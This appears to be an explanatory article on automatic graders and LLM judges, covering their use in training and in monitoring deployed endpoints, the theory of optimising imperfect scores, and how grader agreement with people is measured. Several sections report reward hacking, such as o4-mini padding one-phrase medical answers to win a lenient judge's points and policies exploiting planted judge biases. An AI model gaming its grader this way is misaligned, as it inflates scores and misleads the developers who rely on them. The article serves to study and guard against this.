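# Automatic graders for AI models: their use in training and in monitoring deployed endpoints, and the risk of optimising against them

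## What automatic graders are and how their scores are used

An automatic grader is a program or model that scores another model's output. It takes an answer, usually with the question and sometimes with a correct answer for comparison, and returns a number or a pass-or-fail verdict. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, rely on graders because they need more judgements than people can supply. They use the scores mainly during training, to help decide which outputs the model should produce more often, and after release, to help check whether the service still answers customers as well as it did before.

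Both training and monitoring use a grader's score as a proxy for an answer's true quality, which is harder to measure. True quality here means whether the answer is correct, or useful to the person who asked. Graders measure it imperfectly, and a model in training can raise its score by exploiting a grader's flaws without getting any better.

### Kinds of grader

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide to testing AI systems, defines a grader as "logic that scores some aspect of the agent's performance". An agent here is a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. One task can have several graders, and each grader can apply several checks.

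The simplest grader compares strings. The string check described in *Graders*, a page of OpenAI's developer documentation, returns 1 if the output equals the reference answer (or, in another setting, contains it) and 0 otherwise. This works for a yes-or-no question or the name of a city, but it rejects correct answers written in an unexpected form. Anthropic's engineers describe a benchmark whose grader marked down "96.12" because the reference answer had more decimal places.

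Text similarity graders give partial credit for overlap with a reference answer. Some count the edits needed to turn one text into the other, and others, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the word sequences that the two texts share. These graders can mark down a correct answer over a difference in spacing and give credit to a wrong answer with similar spelling. OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), a worked example, scores o4-mini's single-phrase answers to medical questions with a grader that combines similarity with a small bonus for an exact match. The model got 0.82 for "gallstone ileus" when the reference answer was "gall stone ileus". It got 0.48 for "hypopituitarism" when the reference answer was "pituitary adenoma", a different diagnosis, because the two phrases share many letters.

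A grader can check software by running it. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real bug reports, accepts a solution only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the tests that passed before. A grader can also check anything else that leaves a trace in a computer system. For example, if an agent reports that it has booked a flight, Anthropic recommends looking in the database for the reservation.

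Open-ended answers rarely allow a check of this sort. One alternative is a learned reward model. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a model to give the preferred answer the higher score. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on training, divides graders mainly into learned judges, which teach taste to a model, and programs such as unit tests. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, object that reward models tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting, and need many human comparisons.

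An LLM judge is a language model that scores outputs, usually a general-purpose model prompted with grading instructions. Without a reference answer, the judge is given only the question and the reply, and it has to work out the right answer itself before giving, say, a mark from 1 to 10. With a reference answer, it only has to compare the two, but someone has to supply the reference. The judge can also pick a label. In the grading tools that Microsoft documents, the developer lists the possible labels and marks which of them count as a pass. LLM judges can handle free text and synonyms, but they cost more than graders written in code, can give the same answer different marks on different runs, and make errors that developers have to measure by comparing the judge's marks with those of human experts.

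Many developers combine several kinds of grader. OpenAI gives the example of a model that must extract a person's name and email address. A similarity grader scores the name, where a small misspelling is tolerable, and a string check scores the email address. The final grade is the average of the two scores, so an output with the wrong address cannot score above 0.5.

OpenAI is withdrawing its own version of these tools. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced on 3 June 2026 that it would shut down its Evals platform, including the platform's graders, on 30 November. In its November list, OpenAI described them as read-only and directed users to Promptfoo, another testing tool. Existing customers who still use their fine-tuned models can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027. The documentation is still a convenient overview of the field, and the kinds of grader it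 describes are common well beyond OpenAI.

### Rubrics

A rubric is a written list of weighted criteria that a grader checks one by one. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, based on a reference answer, and had an LLM judge apply them. They treat a pass/fail check as a rubric with a single criterion.

Some criteria describe faults, and these carry negative weights. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the score as

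$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if it does not. A reply earns the weight of each good feature it has and of each fault it avoids. Dividing by the total weight puts the score between 0 and 1.

For example, a customer might write to a shop about a kettle that arrived broken. The reply apologises, confirms a refund within five days, and adds a voucher that the shop's rules do not allow. It does not mention the refund policy.

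| Criterion | Weight | Does it hold? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms the refund and gives a date | +4 | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| Explains the decision by the refund policy | +3 | No | 0 of 3 |
| Acknowledges the customer's frustration | +1 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Promises compensation the policy does not allow | −2 | Yes | 0 of 2 |

The reply scores (4 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 10 = 0.5. If the judge overlooks the voucher, the same text scores 0.7. An empty reply scores 0.2, since it makes no forbidden promise. No item in the list covers whether the refund took place. Anthropic's example of a refund task does cover this, because it adds other kinds of graders to the rubric, which check that the system has processed the refund and that the agent verified the customer's identity first.

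Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score. The developer then does not have to choose numerical weights, but cannot see how the judge balanced the criteria.

### How a score becomes a training signal

The model in training is called the policy, which OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* defines as "a rule for choosing outputs". A rollout is one output sampled from the policy, or one full attempt at a task if the task takes many steps. Developers use the grades of rollouts for training in three ways.

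The most direct way to use the scores is to filter training data. A model produces many attempts, the grader scores them, and the developers fine-tune a model (train it further) on the attempts that passed. For *Marathoner* (2026), a project on agents for very long tasks, researchers had the model Kimi K3 attempt tens of thousands of computer tasks and kept only the runs that passed every unit test. They then trained a much smaller model on the 40,820 successful runs, which came from three agent programs. Here a stronger model produced the attempts, but developers also filter attempts by the model they are training. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) calls the method standard for agents and reports that discarding failed runs raised the share of SWE-bench Verified problems solved by 2.4%. The paper's own variant raised the share by 3.7%. It kept the failed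 runs and had an LLM judge mark the faulty steps, so that the model saw those steps without learning to imitate them.

Any grader that can accept or reject outputs can be used to filter training data. *RubricHub* (2026) generated several answers to each question, dropped those that scored below a threshold on the rubric, and kept the best. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for agents that act in the physical world, reused the correctness check from its reinforcement learning as the filter and added an LLM judge to screen the reasoning, which left about a million examples. A false acceptance, meaning a bad output that the grader passes, goes into the training set as an example for the model to copy.

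A grader can also choose between answers. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the model's developers sampled several replies to each prompt and had a judge model score their helpfulness from 1 to 10. They paired the top reply, as the "chosen" answer, with the bottom one, as the "rejected" answer. They then applied direct preference optimisation, a method that makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. In its standard form, the method uses only the order of the two answers, so it treats a 9 against a 3 the same as a 9 against an 8, even though the smaller gap may be only noise in the judge's scores. The developers therefore kept a helpfulness pair only if the top score exceeded 6 and the gap was at least 2. They also dropped pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, because a consistent difference in length could have taught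 the model being trained to write long or short answers regardless of content.

Reinforcement learning uses the grader throughout training. The policy answers prompts, the grader scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The cycle then repeats with the adjusted policy. The grader used in this way is called the training grader, and its score is the reward. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt in sets of about 20,000 prompts, so one pass through a set required about 320,000 grades.

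A raw score is hard to learn from, because 0.5 may be a fine result on a difficult question and a poor one on an easy question. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, solves this by comparing each rollout with the others for the same prompt. The result is the group-normalised advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the policy writes four replies to the customer with the broken kettle. The first does everything right and scores 1. The second is the reply in the table, at 0.5. The third explains the policy and promises no voucher, but neither confirms the refund nor apologises, which also comes to (3 + 2) / 10 = 0.5. The fourth offers only the voucher and scores 0. The mean is 0.5, so the differences from it are 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. Their squares average 0.125, the square root of which, 0.354, is the standard deviation. Dividing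 gives advantages of about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The algorithm makes the first reply more likely and the fourth less likely, and the two in the middle add nothing of their own to the update, although they have quite different faults. (Software that divides the squares by three instead of four arrives at ±1.22.)

Only relative scores matter in this calculation. Grades of 0.60, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.50 yield the same advantages as 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If the rollouts differ only in a trivial feature that raises the grade, such as a bulleted list, that feature can therefore push the policy as hard as the difference between a good reply and a useless one. Dr. GRPO, a variant, omits the division by the standard deviation, so the push from the first set of grades is a tenth of the push from the second.

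When all the rollouts get the same grade, every advantage is zero. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated how often this happens with pass/fail grades. If the policy passes with probability $p$ and the group has $G$ rollouts, the chance of a unanimous group is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a problem that the policy solves one time in twenty, a group of eight is unanimous about two times in three. Across the 215,608 problems in a mathematics dataset with recorded success rates, the figure for groups of eight was 44%. OpenAI's practical advice is consistent with this result. It holds that a model that never succeeds at a task cannot learn it this way, and that a model learns more from a score that moves gradually than from a pass/fail grade. A lenient grader can cause the same problem by giving most rollouts the same score. *Reinforcement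 Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) shows that such a group contributes almost nothing to training, however many of its rollouts were wrong.

### Scoring a deployed endpoint

An endpoint is the address at which a deployed model answers requests, together with the software and settings that serve the model. Its behaviour can change when a developer replaces the model, edits the standing instructions or alters the serving software. To detect such changes, developers send the endpoint's answers to a grader, which can be the same one they used in training. OpenAI, for example, built its reinforcement fine-tuning and testing services on the same set of graders.

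One way to monitor a deployed model is to ask it a fixed list of questions repeatedly. Anthropic recommends that when a model passes nearly all of a set of tests that were once difficult for it, those tests "graduate" into a suite that runs continuously, where a drop in the score signals that something has broken. The other way is to grade responses to a sample of live customer requests, which catches problems that nobody thought to write a test for. But live requests come without an answer key, which rules out most string and similarity graders. That leaves judges that don't need a reference answer, rubrics, and checks on format or database state.

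A change in score can have different causes in each setting. In training, a rising reward can mean that the policy has improved, that it has found a weakness in the grader, or both, and the reward curve looks the same in every case. On fixed questions the inputs don't change, so a drop comes from a change in the endpoint, from chance (models vary from run to run), or from the grader, for instance after an update to the model behind an LLM judge. Grading can affect a score more than the model does. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, and 95% after Anthropic's staff had corrected faults in the grading and the tasks and made the software around the model less restrictive. With live traffic, a drop can also mean that customers have begun to ask harder questions.

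Monitoring has an advantage over training because nothing adjusts the model's weights to raise the monitor's score, although developers start optimising against the monitor if they choose prompts or model versions by that score. The advantage shrinks if the monitor is also the training grader. A model that learned to exploit the grader in training will keep doing so after deployment, and the grader will keep giving it high scores. Detecting this requires a reference grader that is stronger or independent and that developers kept out of training.

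### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the training grader's score in ways that do not raise true quality. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Mahmoud and colleagues describe two ways it can happen. The grader may credit a criterion that the answer does not meet, as with the overlooked voucher, or it may apply every criterion correctly while the list leaves out something that matters, such as whether the refund took place. OpenAI warns its customers about "grader hacking", which it says shows up as high scores from model graders and low scores from human experts. Reward hacking can also happen when the grader is a program. Verma, whose book covers only rewards computed by programs, mentions a reward that rose for 1,302 training steps while accuracy fell.

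OpenAI's medical example went through the whole sequence on 100 training questions. The engineers first rewarded o4-mini with the mixture of text similarity and exact match, and the reward stayed flat. They then used GPT-4.1 as a judge that gave points for clinical synonyms, diseases of the same family and shared terms. Scores jumped, sometimes by 20 to 30 percentage points, because o4-mini began padding its one-phrase answers with synonyms, doses and entire treatment plans. When the correct answer was aspirin, for example, it answered with chewable aspirin at a stated dose plus nitroglycerin. The engineers rewrote the judge's instructions, put 90% of the weight on clinical meaning and added worked examples. After training against the new version, the model averaged 0.72 on 100 test questions, against 0.67 for the original o4-mini. Some of that gain is probably real, but the grader that supplied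 the reward also produced both scores, and the engineers had checked it with another model, o3, although they advise others to use medical experts.

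## What theory says about optimising an imperfect score

The simplest mathematical model of a grader divides the score of an output into two parts:

$$S = Q + E$$

where $Q$ is the output's true quality and $E$ is the grader's error. In the kettle example, the judge that overlooked the forbidden voucher gave 0.7 to a reply that deserved 0.5, an error of +0.2. Errors can also be negative, as when a string check rejects a correct answer.

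Training and selection both favour outputs with a high score $S$, which can come from high quality or from a large positive error. How much of the gain in $S$ reflects higher quality depends on the size of the errors, how often extreme ones occur, and whether the errors correlate with features the policy can change.

### Independent, normal errors

Best-of-n sampling is the easiest form of optimisation to analyse. The policy writes $n$ answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, with 0 representing the policy's average output. The score, their sum, then has variance 2 and a standard deviation of 1.414. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is 2.51 × 1.414, or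 about 3.55.

To work out how much of this is quality, one can use a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. When both means are 0, it reads:

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S=s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

With equal variances the fraction is one half, so the winner's expected quality is about 1.77. The other half of the apparent gain is error. The developer still gets a much better answer than average, but selecting with a perfect grader would have given an expected quality of 2.51.

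The apparent gain is larger when the grader is less accurate. If the variance of the error is 3 instead of 1, the winner's expected score rises to 5.02 while its expected quality falls to 1.25. In both cases, though, expected quality keeps rising as $n$ grows, so independent normal errors make the score exaggerate the improvement but never make further optimisation harmful.

### Measuring the pressure

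To compare how hard different procedures optimise, researchers measure how far each one moves the policy from its starting point. The usual measure is the KL divergence. It takes the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over the outputs of the new policy. If nothing has changed, it is 0. For best-of-n the standard formula is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

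The formula above comes from ranking all possible outputs by score, where $u$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of outputs that score lower than a given one. Ordinary sampling makes every value of $u$ equally likely. Keeping the best of $n$ multiplies the likelihood of each value by $n u^{n-1}$, and averaging the logarithm of this factor over the outputs kept gives the formula. For $n = 100$ the result is about 3.6 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

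Many papers treated this formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. The formula is nearly exact when every possible output is rare, as with long free text. If the policy has only two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit.

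The formula depends on $n$ but not on the grader, so it measures how hard the search was but not how much of the gain is real. KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. Gao and colleagues measured how quality changes under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence for the same improvement.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the error in a score is heavy-tailed and the quality of the outputs is not. A very high score then almost always comes from a very large error, because such an error is much more likely than exceptional quality. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if error and quality are independent and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier, the average quality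 of outputs scoring above a threshold approaches the average for all outputs as the threshold rises.

Much the same happens in a cruder example, where the errors are normal as before, but one output in a thousand, whatever its quality, triggers a fault that makes the grader award its maximum mark of 20.

| Answers sampled (n) | KL formula (nats) | Expected score, normal errors | Expected quality, normal errors | Expected quality, with the fault |
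|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

With 100 samples the fault hardly matters, because nine times in ten no sample triggers it. With 10,000, at least one sample almost certainly does, and the winner is then an output picked at random. A bounded score cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, and Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward rules out their catastrophic case. But the last column shows that quality can still fall when the score has a maximum.

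In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward, to keep the policy close to its starting point. Kwa and colleagues also proved that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies can raise their score with almost no penalty. Suppose the chance of an error larger than $t$ is $1/t^3$. Errors above 1,000 then occur in one output in a billion. A policy that produces such outputs one time in a thousand raises its average score by at least a point, and its KL divergence is only about 0.013 nats. If it instead produces errors above a million one time in a million, its average score again rises by at least a point, but the KL divergence is less than 0.00003 nats. With normal errors of variance 1, raising the average error by a point requires a KL divergence of at least half a nat. In the heavy-tailed case, nearly all the policy's outputs are the same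 as before, so average quality does not improve.

The proof shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of texts, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. A search for texts with unusually high rewards found none that would make the strategy worthwhile. They did not test LLM judges. In their theory, if errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, the best policy's quality rises without limit as developers relax the penalty.

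### Errors that follow features of the output

Even if a score's errors are light-tailed, optimising it may not improve quality when error and quality are related. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this dependence is why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall when they optimised hard against reward models.

Answer length is the standard example. Let $L$ be the length of an answer in some unit, and let its quality be $2L - L^2$, which rises up to a length of 1 and then falls. Suppose the grader adds $L$ to the quality, so the score is $3L - L^2$, which peaks at a length of 1.5. If a policy starts with very short answers and is trained to raise this score, score and quality both rise until the length reaches 1, where quality is at its maximum of 1. Between lengths of 1 and 1.5, the score rises from 2 to 2.25 while quality falls to 0.75. If the grader adds $4L$ instead, the score peaks at a length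 of 3, where quality is −3, far below its starting value of about 0.

This example contains no randomness. In reinforcement learning, an error that varies randomly between gradings mostly averages out over thousands of updates, but extra credit for length pushes every update in the same direction. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore write an LLM judge's score as true reward plus bias plus noise. They gave a judge known biases, such as extra credit for particular words or for self-praise, and the policy exploited them in six of eight settings.

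Dependence can turn even normal errors harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the earlier formula to errors that correlate with quality. If $a$ is the variance of quality, $b$ the variance of error and $c$ their covariance, then at high scores each extra point of score brings

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}$$

points of quality. This is positive whenever quality varies more than error does, which is the case they treat. But take $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, which describes a grader with large errors that mostly favour bad outputs. The fraction is then −0.25, and the best of 100 answers by score is worse than an average answer. With heavy tails the result can be more extreme. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the largest errors fall on the worst outputs, and selecting for score drives quality to its lowest possible value.

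A grader can also mislead when it has no bias at any level of quality, so checking only for bias would not reveal the problem. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normal with variance 1, and the grader is exact for very good and very bad outputs. For mediocre outputs, those within one standard deviation of the average, its errors have mean 0 and a standard deviation of 2. To score above 6, an output must either be six standard deviations better than average, which happens about once in a billion outputs, or be mediocre and receive a large positive error, which happens about once in a thousand. However high the threshold, the expected quality of the outputs above it stays below 1. The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1 because a high threshold favours the best of the mediocre outputs with large errors. If errors were independent of quality, expected quality would rise without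 limit as the threshold rose.

### Whether any proxy is safe

These examples all assume a particular kind of error. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe against any error and any method of optimisation. Write $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ for the average proxy score of a policy $\pi$, and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ for its average true reward. They call the pair of rewards hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

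$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

In other words, moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the score and makes the result worse.

The paper's example is a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each, but whose proxy rewards only the attic and bedroom. If the robot only chooses which rooms to clean, this proxy is safe, because a set of rooms with a higher proxy score is never worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together, which are worth more to the owner.

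The first proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time and otherwise doing nothing earns 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5, while always cleaning the kitchen earns 0 and is worth 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If the set of available policies includes every small adjustment to the probabilities of some policy, then a proxy is unhackable only if it is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value, or if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does. This is because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If neither of two such sums is constant, and one never rises while the other falls across a whole region of policies, then both must rank the policies in that region in the same order. The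 problem remains even among policies that are already nearly optimal. For a finite list of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward, provided that the policies don't all behave alike.

Language models choose each word at random from a distribution that training can adjust in small steps, so they resemble the first case much more than the second. Almost every grader is therefore hackable in practice. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a single misordered pair of policies makes a grader hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to move from one policy to the other. The grader with independent normal errors misorders many pairs of outputs, yet selecting by its score still improved quality at every $n$. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and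 *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that it does not show whether the trained policy is good or bad.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking that is closer to what a developer wants to know. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a starting policy, and the optimised policy must end up worse than that starting policy. This excludes some overoptimisation, as in the first length example, where quality fell from 1 to 0.75 but stayed above its starting value of 0.

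### Kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimisation can separate a measure from its goal.

| Kind | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors | The best of 100 answers owes half its score to error |
| Extremal | Optimisation reaches outputs unlike those for which the score was a good guide | Longer answers were better up to a page, and the policy now writes ten |
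| Causal | Changing a feature that merely accompanies quality raises the score alone | Informative answers tend to be long, so the policy adds padding |
| Adversarial | Someone with a different goal works on the measure | People breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. A developer who knows the variances can still correct the estimate, by reading 3.55 as 1.77, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the regressional effect the easiest kind to deal with for that reason. The extremal effect is harder to anticipate because predicting it means extrapolating beyond the cases where anyone has observed the relationship between score and quality. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the eventual decline in quality in their experiments to the extremal effect.

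### When optimising a proxy still helps

Recent theory examines when a proxy fails, not just whether it can. For best-of-n, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, under mild conditions, true quality either moves in one direction as $n$ grows or has exactly one turning point, which the paper calls the hacking threshold. In the example of the faulty grader, this threshold lies between 100 and 200 samples. A developer who can measure true quality at a few values of $n$ can therefore look for a single best value, but cannot find it from the score alone.

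Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give an exact condition for reinforcement learning with a pass/fail grader. Let $p$ be the share of outputs that the grader accepts and $h$ the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. The share of correct outputs is then $p(1-h)$. Suppose training raises $p$ from 50% to 60% while $h$ doubles from 10% to 20%. Correct outputs still increase, from 45% to 48%. If $h$ reaches 30% instead, they fall to 42%, although the reward curve is identical. In general, correctness falls while reward rises whenever

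$$p\,\dot h > (1-h)\,\dot p$$

where the dots stand for rates of change. The analysis assumes a fixed grader that never rejects a correct answer.

Moya and colleagues also explain why $h$ might grow. A false acceptance earns the same reward as a correct answer, so the more false acceptances the policy produces, the more strongly training reinforces them. Whether $h$ grows also depends on what else training reinforces, since changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones can make false acceptances either more or less likely.

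Some grading errors do no harm, and a few are useful. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed policy gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO. In their simplest case, training pushes an output up or down in proportion to its probability times its advantage, which here is its reward minus the average reward. A wrong reward therefore matters little if the policy almost never produces the output. A wrong reward that is below the policy's average at the start of training also usually does no harm, unless the output was one of the best.

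The useful grading errors are those that mark down mediocre outputs. Suppose a policy gives a mediocre answer, with a true reward of 0.5, half of the time, and an excellent one, with a reward of 1, one time in a thousand, while its other answers earn 0. The average reward is 0.251. The push on each answer is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds that average, which is 0.5 × 0.249, or about 0.125, for the mediocre answer and 0.001 × 0.749, or about 0.0007, for the excellent one. Training therefore mostly reinforces the mediocre answer, and Shang and colleagues prove that the policy can stay near such answers for an arbitrarily long time. If a grader wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, only the excellent answer gets a positive push.

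This qualifies OpenAI's advice to prefer scores that move gradually, because partial credit can hinder a policy's training if partly correct answers are much easier to produce than fully correct ones. The proofs cover a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients. Shang and colleagues also used the theory to weight a reward model's ranking mistakes by their expected harm to training. The weighted measures usually predicted the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

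Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that policies that settle on sharp peaks of the score are more likely to be exploiting the grader's errors. If true quality changes smoothly, two nearly identical answers cannot differ much in quality, so a large gap between their scores means that the grader is wrong about at least one. The argument does not cover broad regions where the grader is consistently wrong, and it relies on a continuous action space, which language models do not have.

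### Missing measurements

All these results depend on assumptions about the grader's errors, but neither a theorem nor the training record can establish their size and shape in a real grader. Moya and colleagues compare two situations with the same pass/fail grader. In one, every accepted answer is correct, and in the other some are wrong. The policy receives the same rewards in both, so the prompts, answers, scores and gradients have the same distribution. No method that uses only these records can tell the situations apart, so developers need judgements of correctness from outside the training loop.

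Even with outside judgements, the errors that matter most under strong optimisation are the hardest to find. If experts check 200 ordinary outputs for the fault that affects one in a thousand, there is an 82% chance that they won't see it. A search over 1,000 samples for a single prompt has a 63% chance of producing the fault at least once, and will return a faulty output whenever one appears.

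## How well graders agree with people

Developers usually measure a grader's errors by comparing its verdicts with people's. They have people label each output in a sample good or bad, run the grader on the same outputs, and count the disagreements. The result depends on which outputs are in the sample, how reliably people can label them, and which measure of agreement the developers report.

### Measures of agreement

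Suppose people label 200 replies from a customer service model and find 140 good and 60 bad. A grader then marks the same replies.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good replies | 133 | 7 | 140 |
| Bad replies | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 145 | 55 | 200 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the human labels (here 181 of 200, or 90.5%). The false-acceptance rate is the share of bad replies that the grader passes (12 of 60, or 20%), and the false-rejection rate is the share of good replies that it fails (7 of 140, or 5%). A developer who filters training data with this grader also needs to know the share of accepted replies that are bad (12 of 145, or 8.3%).

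Accuracy can make a useless grader look good. A grader that accepts everything scores 70% on this sample, and it would score 95% on a sample where 95% of the replies were good. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by taking out the agreement expected from chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the grader and the people each gave verdicts at random while keeping their own share of "good" ones. People call 70% of the replies good and the grader accepts 72.5%, so $p_e$ is 0.7 × 0.725 + 0.3 × 0.275 = 0.59, and kappa is 0.315 / 0.41, or 0.77. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the grader that accepts everything.

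Kappa also changes with the mix of good and bad outputs. If the same grader, with the same two error rates, marks a sample in which 95% of the outputs are good, its accuracy rises to 94% and its kappa falls to 0.55. Youden's J, the share of good outputs that the grader accepts minus the share of bad ones that it accepts, doesn't depend on the mix and is 0.75 in both samples. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends publishing J, with a confidence interval, alongside any result that relies on an LLM judge.

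Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, tolerates missing labels, and can give credit for near misses. It is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between marks for the same output and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between any two marks in the data. Suppose one rater gives four answers 1, 3, 4 and 5 out of 5, and another gives them 2, 3, 5 and 5. Kappa in its basic form is only 0.38, because it treats a 4 against a 5 as a complete disagreement. With squared differences as the measure of disagreement, $D_o$ is 0.5 and $D_e$ is 4.57, so alpha is 0.89.

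Many papers on rubrics report macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for good and bad replies. The F1 score for good replies is twice the number that both the grader and people call good, divided by the sum of the numbers that each calls good. Here that is 266 / 285, or 0.93. For bad replies it is 96 / 115, or 0.83, so macro-F1 is 0.88. Because the two scores count equally, a grader cannot get a high macro-F1 by doing well only on the more common kind of reply.

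Small samples limit all of these measures. The guide to OpenJudge, a grading library from ModelScope, recommends at least 100 labelled examples in total and at least 20 in each category. But if a grader passes 4 of 20 bad replies, its underlying false-acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 42%. The guide also notes that 70% accuracy may be excellent or poor, depending on how hard the task is.

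### Results by subject

LLM judges became popular partly because of an early success. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 and human experts choose between pairs of answers to 80 two-part questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. The questions were general ones on which people mostly agreed, and the models that wrote the answers differed widely in ability.

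Medicine is a harder test. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) contains 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. When OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's decisions on single criteria with those of physicians, GPT-4.1 scored above the average physician in five of seven themes. Mahmoud and colleagues tested three newer models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, against human graders in medicine and science. The models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1 (out of 100), within the range that HealthBench reports for agreement between people.

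Cheaper models do worse, and developers often choose them for training because a training run needs so many grades. Mahmoud and colleagues used the majority verdict of the three frontier models to check other graders on 1,000 medical and 1,000 scientific questions. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, matched the panel on 92% of criteria in both subjects. GPT-4o-mini matched it on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. Qwen3-30B-A3B matched it on only 62% in medicine, and nearly all its errors were lenient. It gave credit that the panel refused on 37.1% of medical criteria, and the reverse happened on 1.0%. These figures measure agreement with other models, whose own agreement with people is well short of perfect. The answers also came from a model that had not been trained against any of these graders, so the figures don't show how accurate the graders would remain during training.

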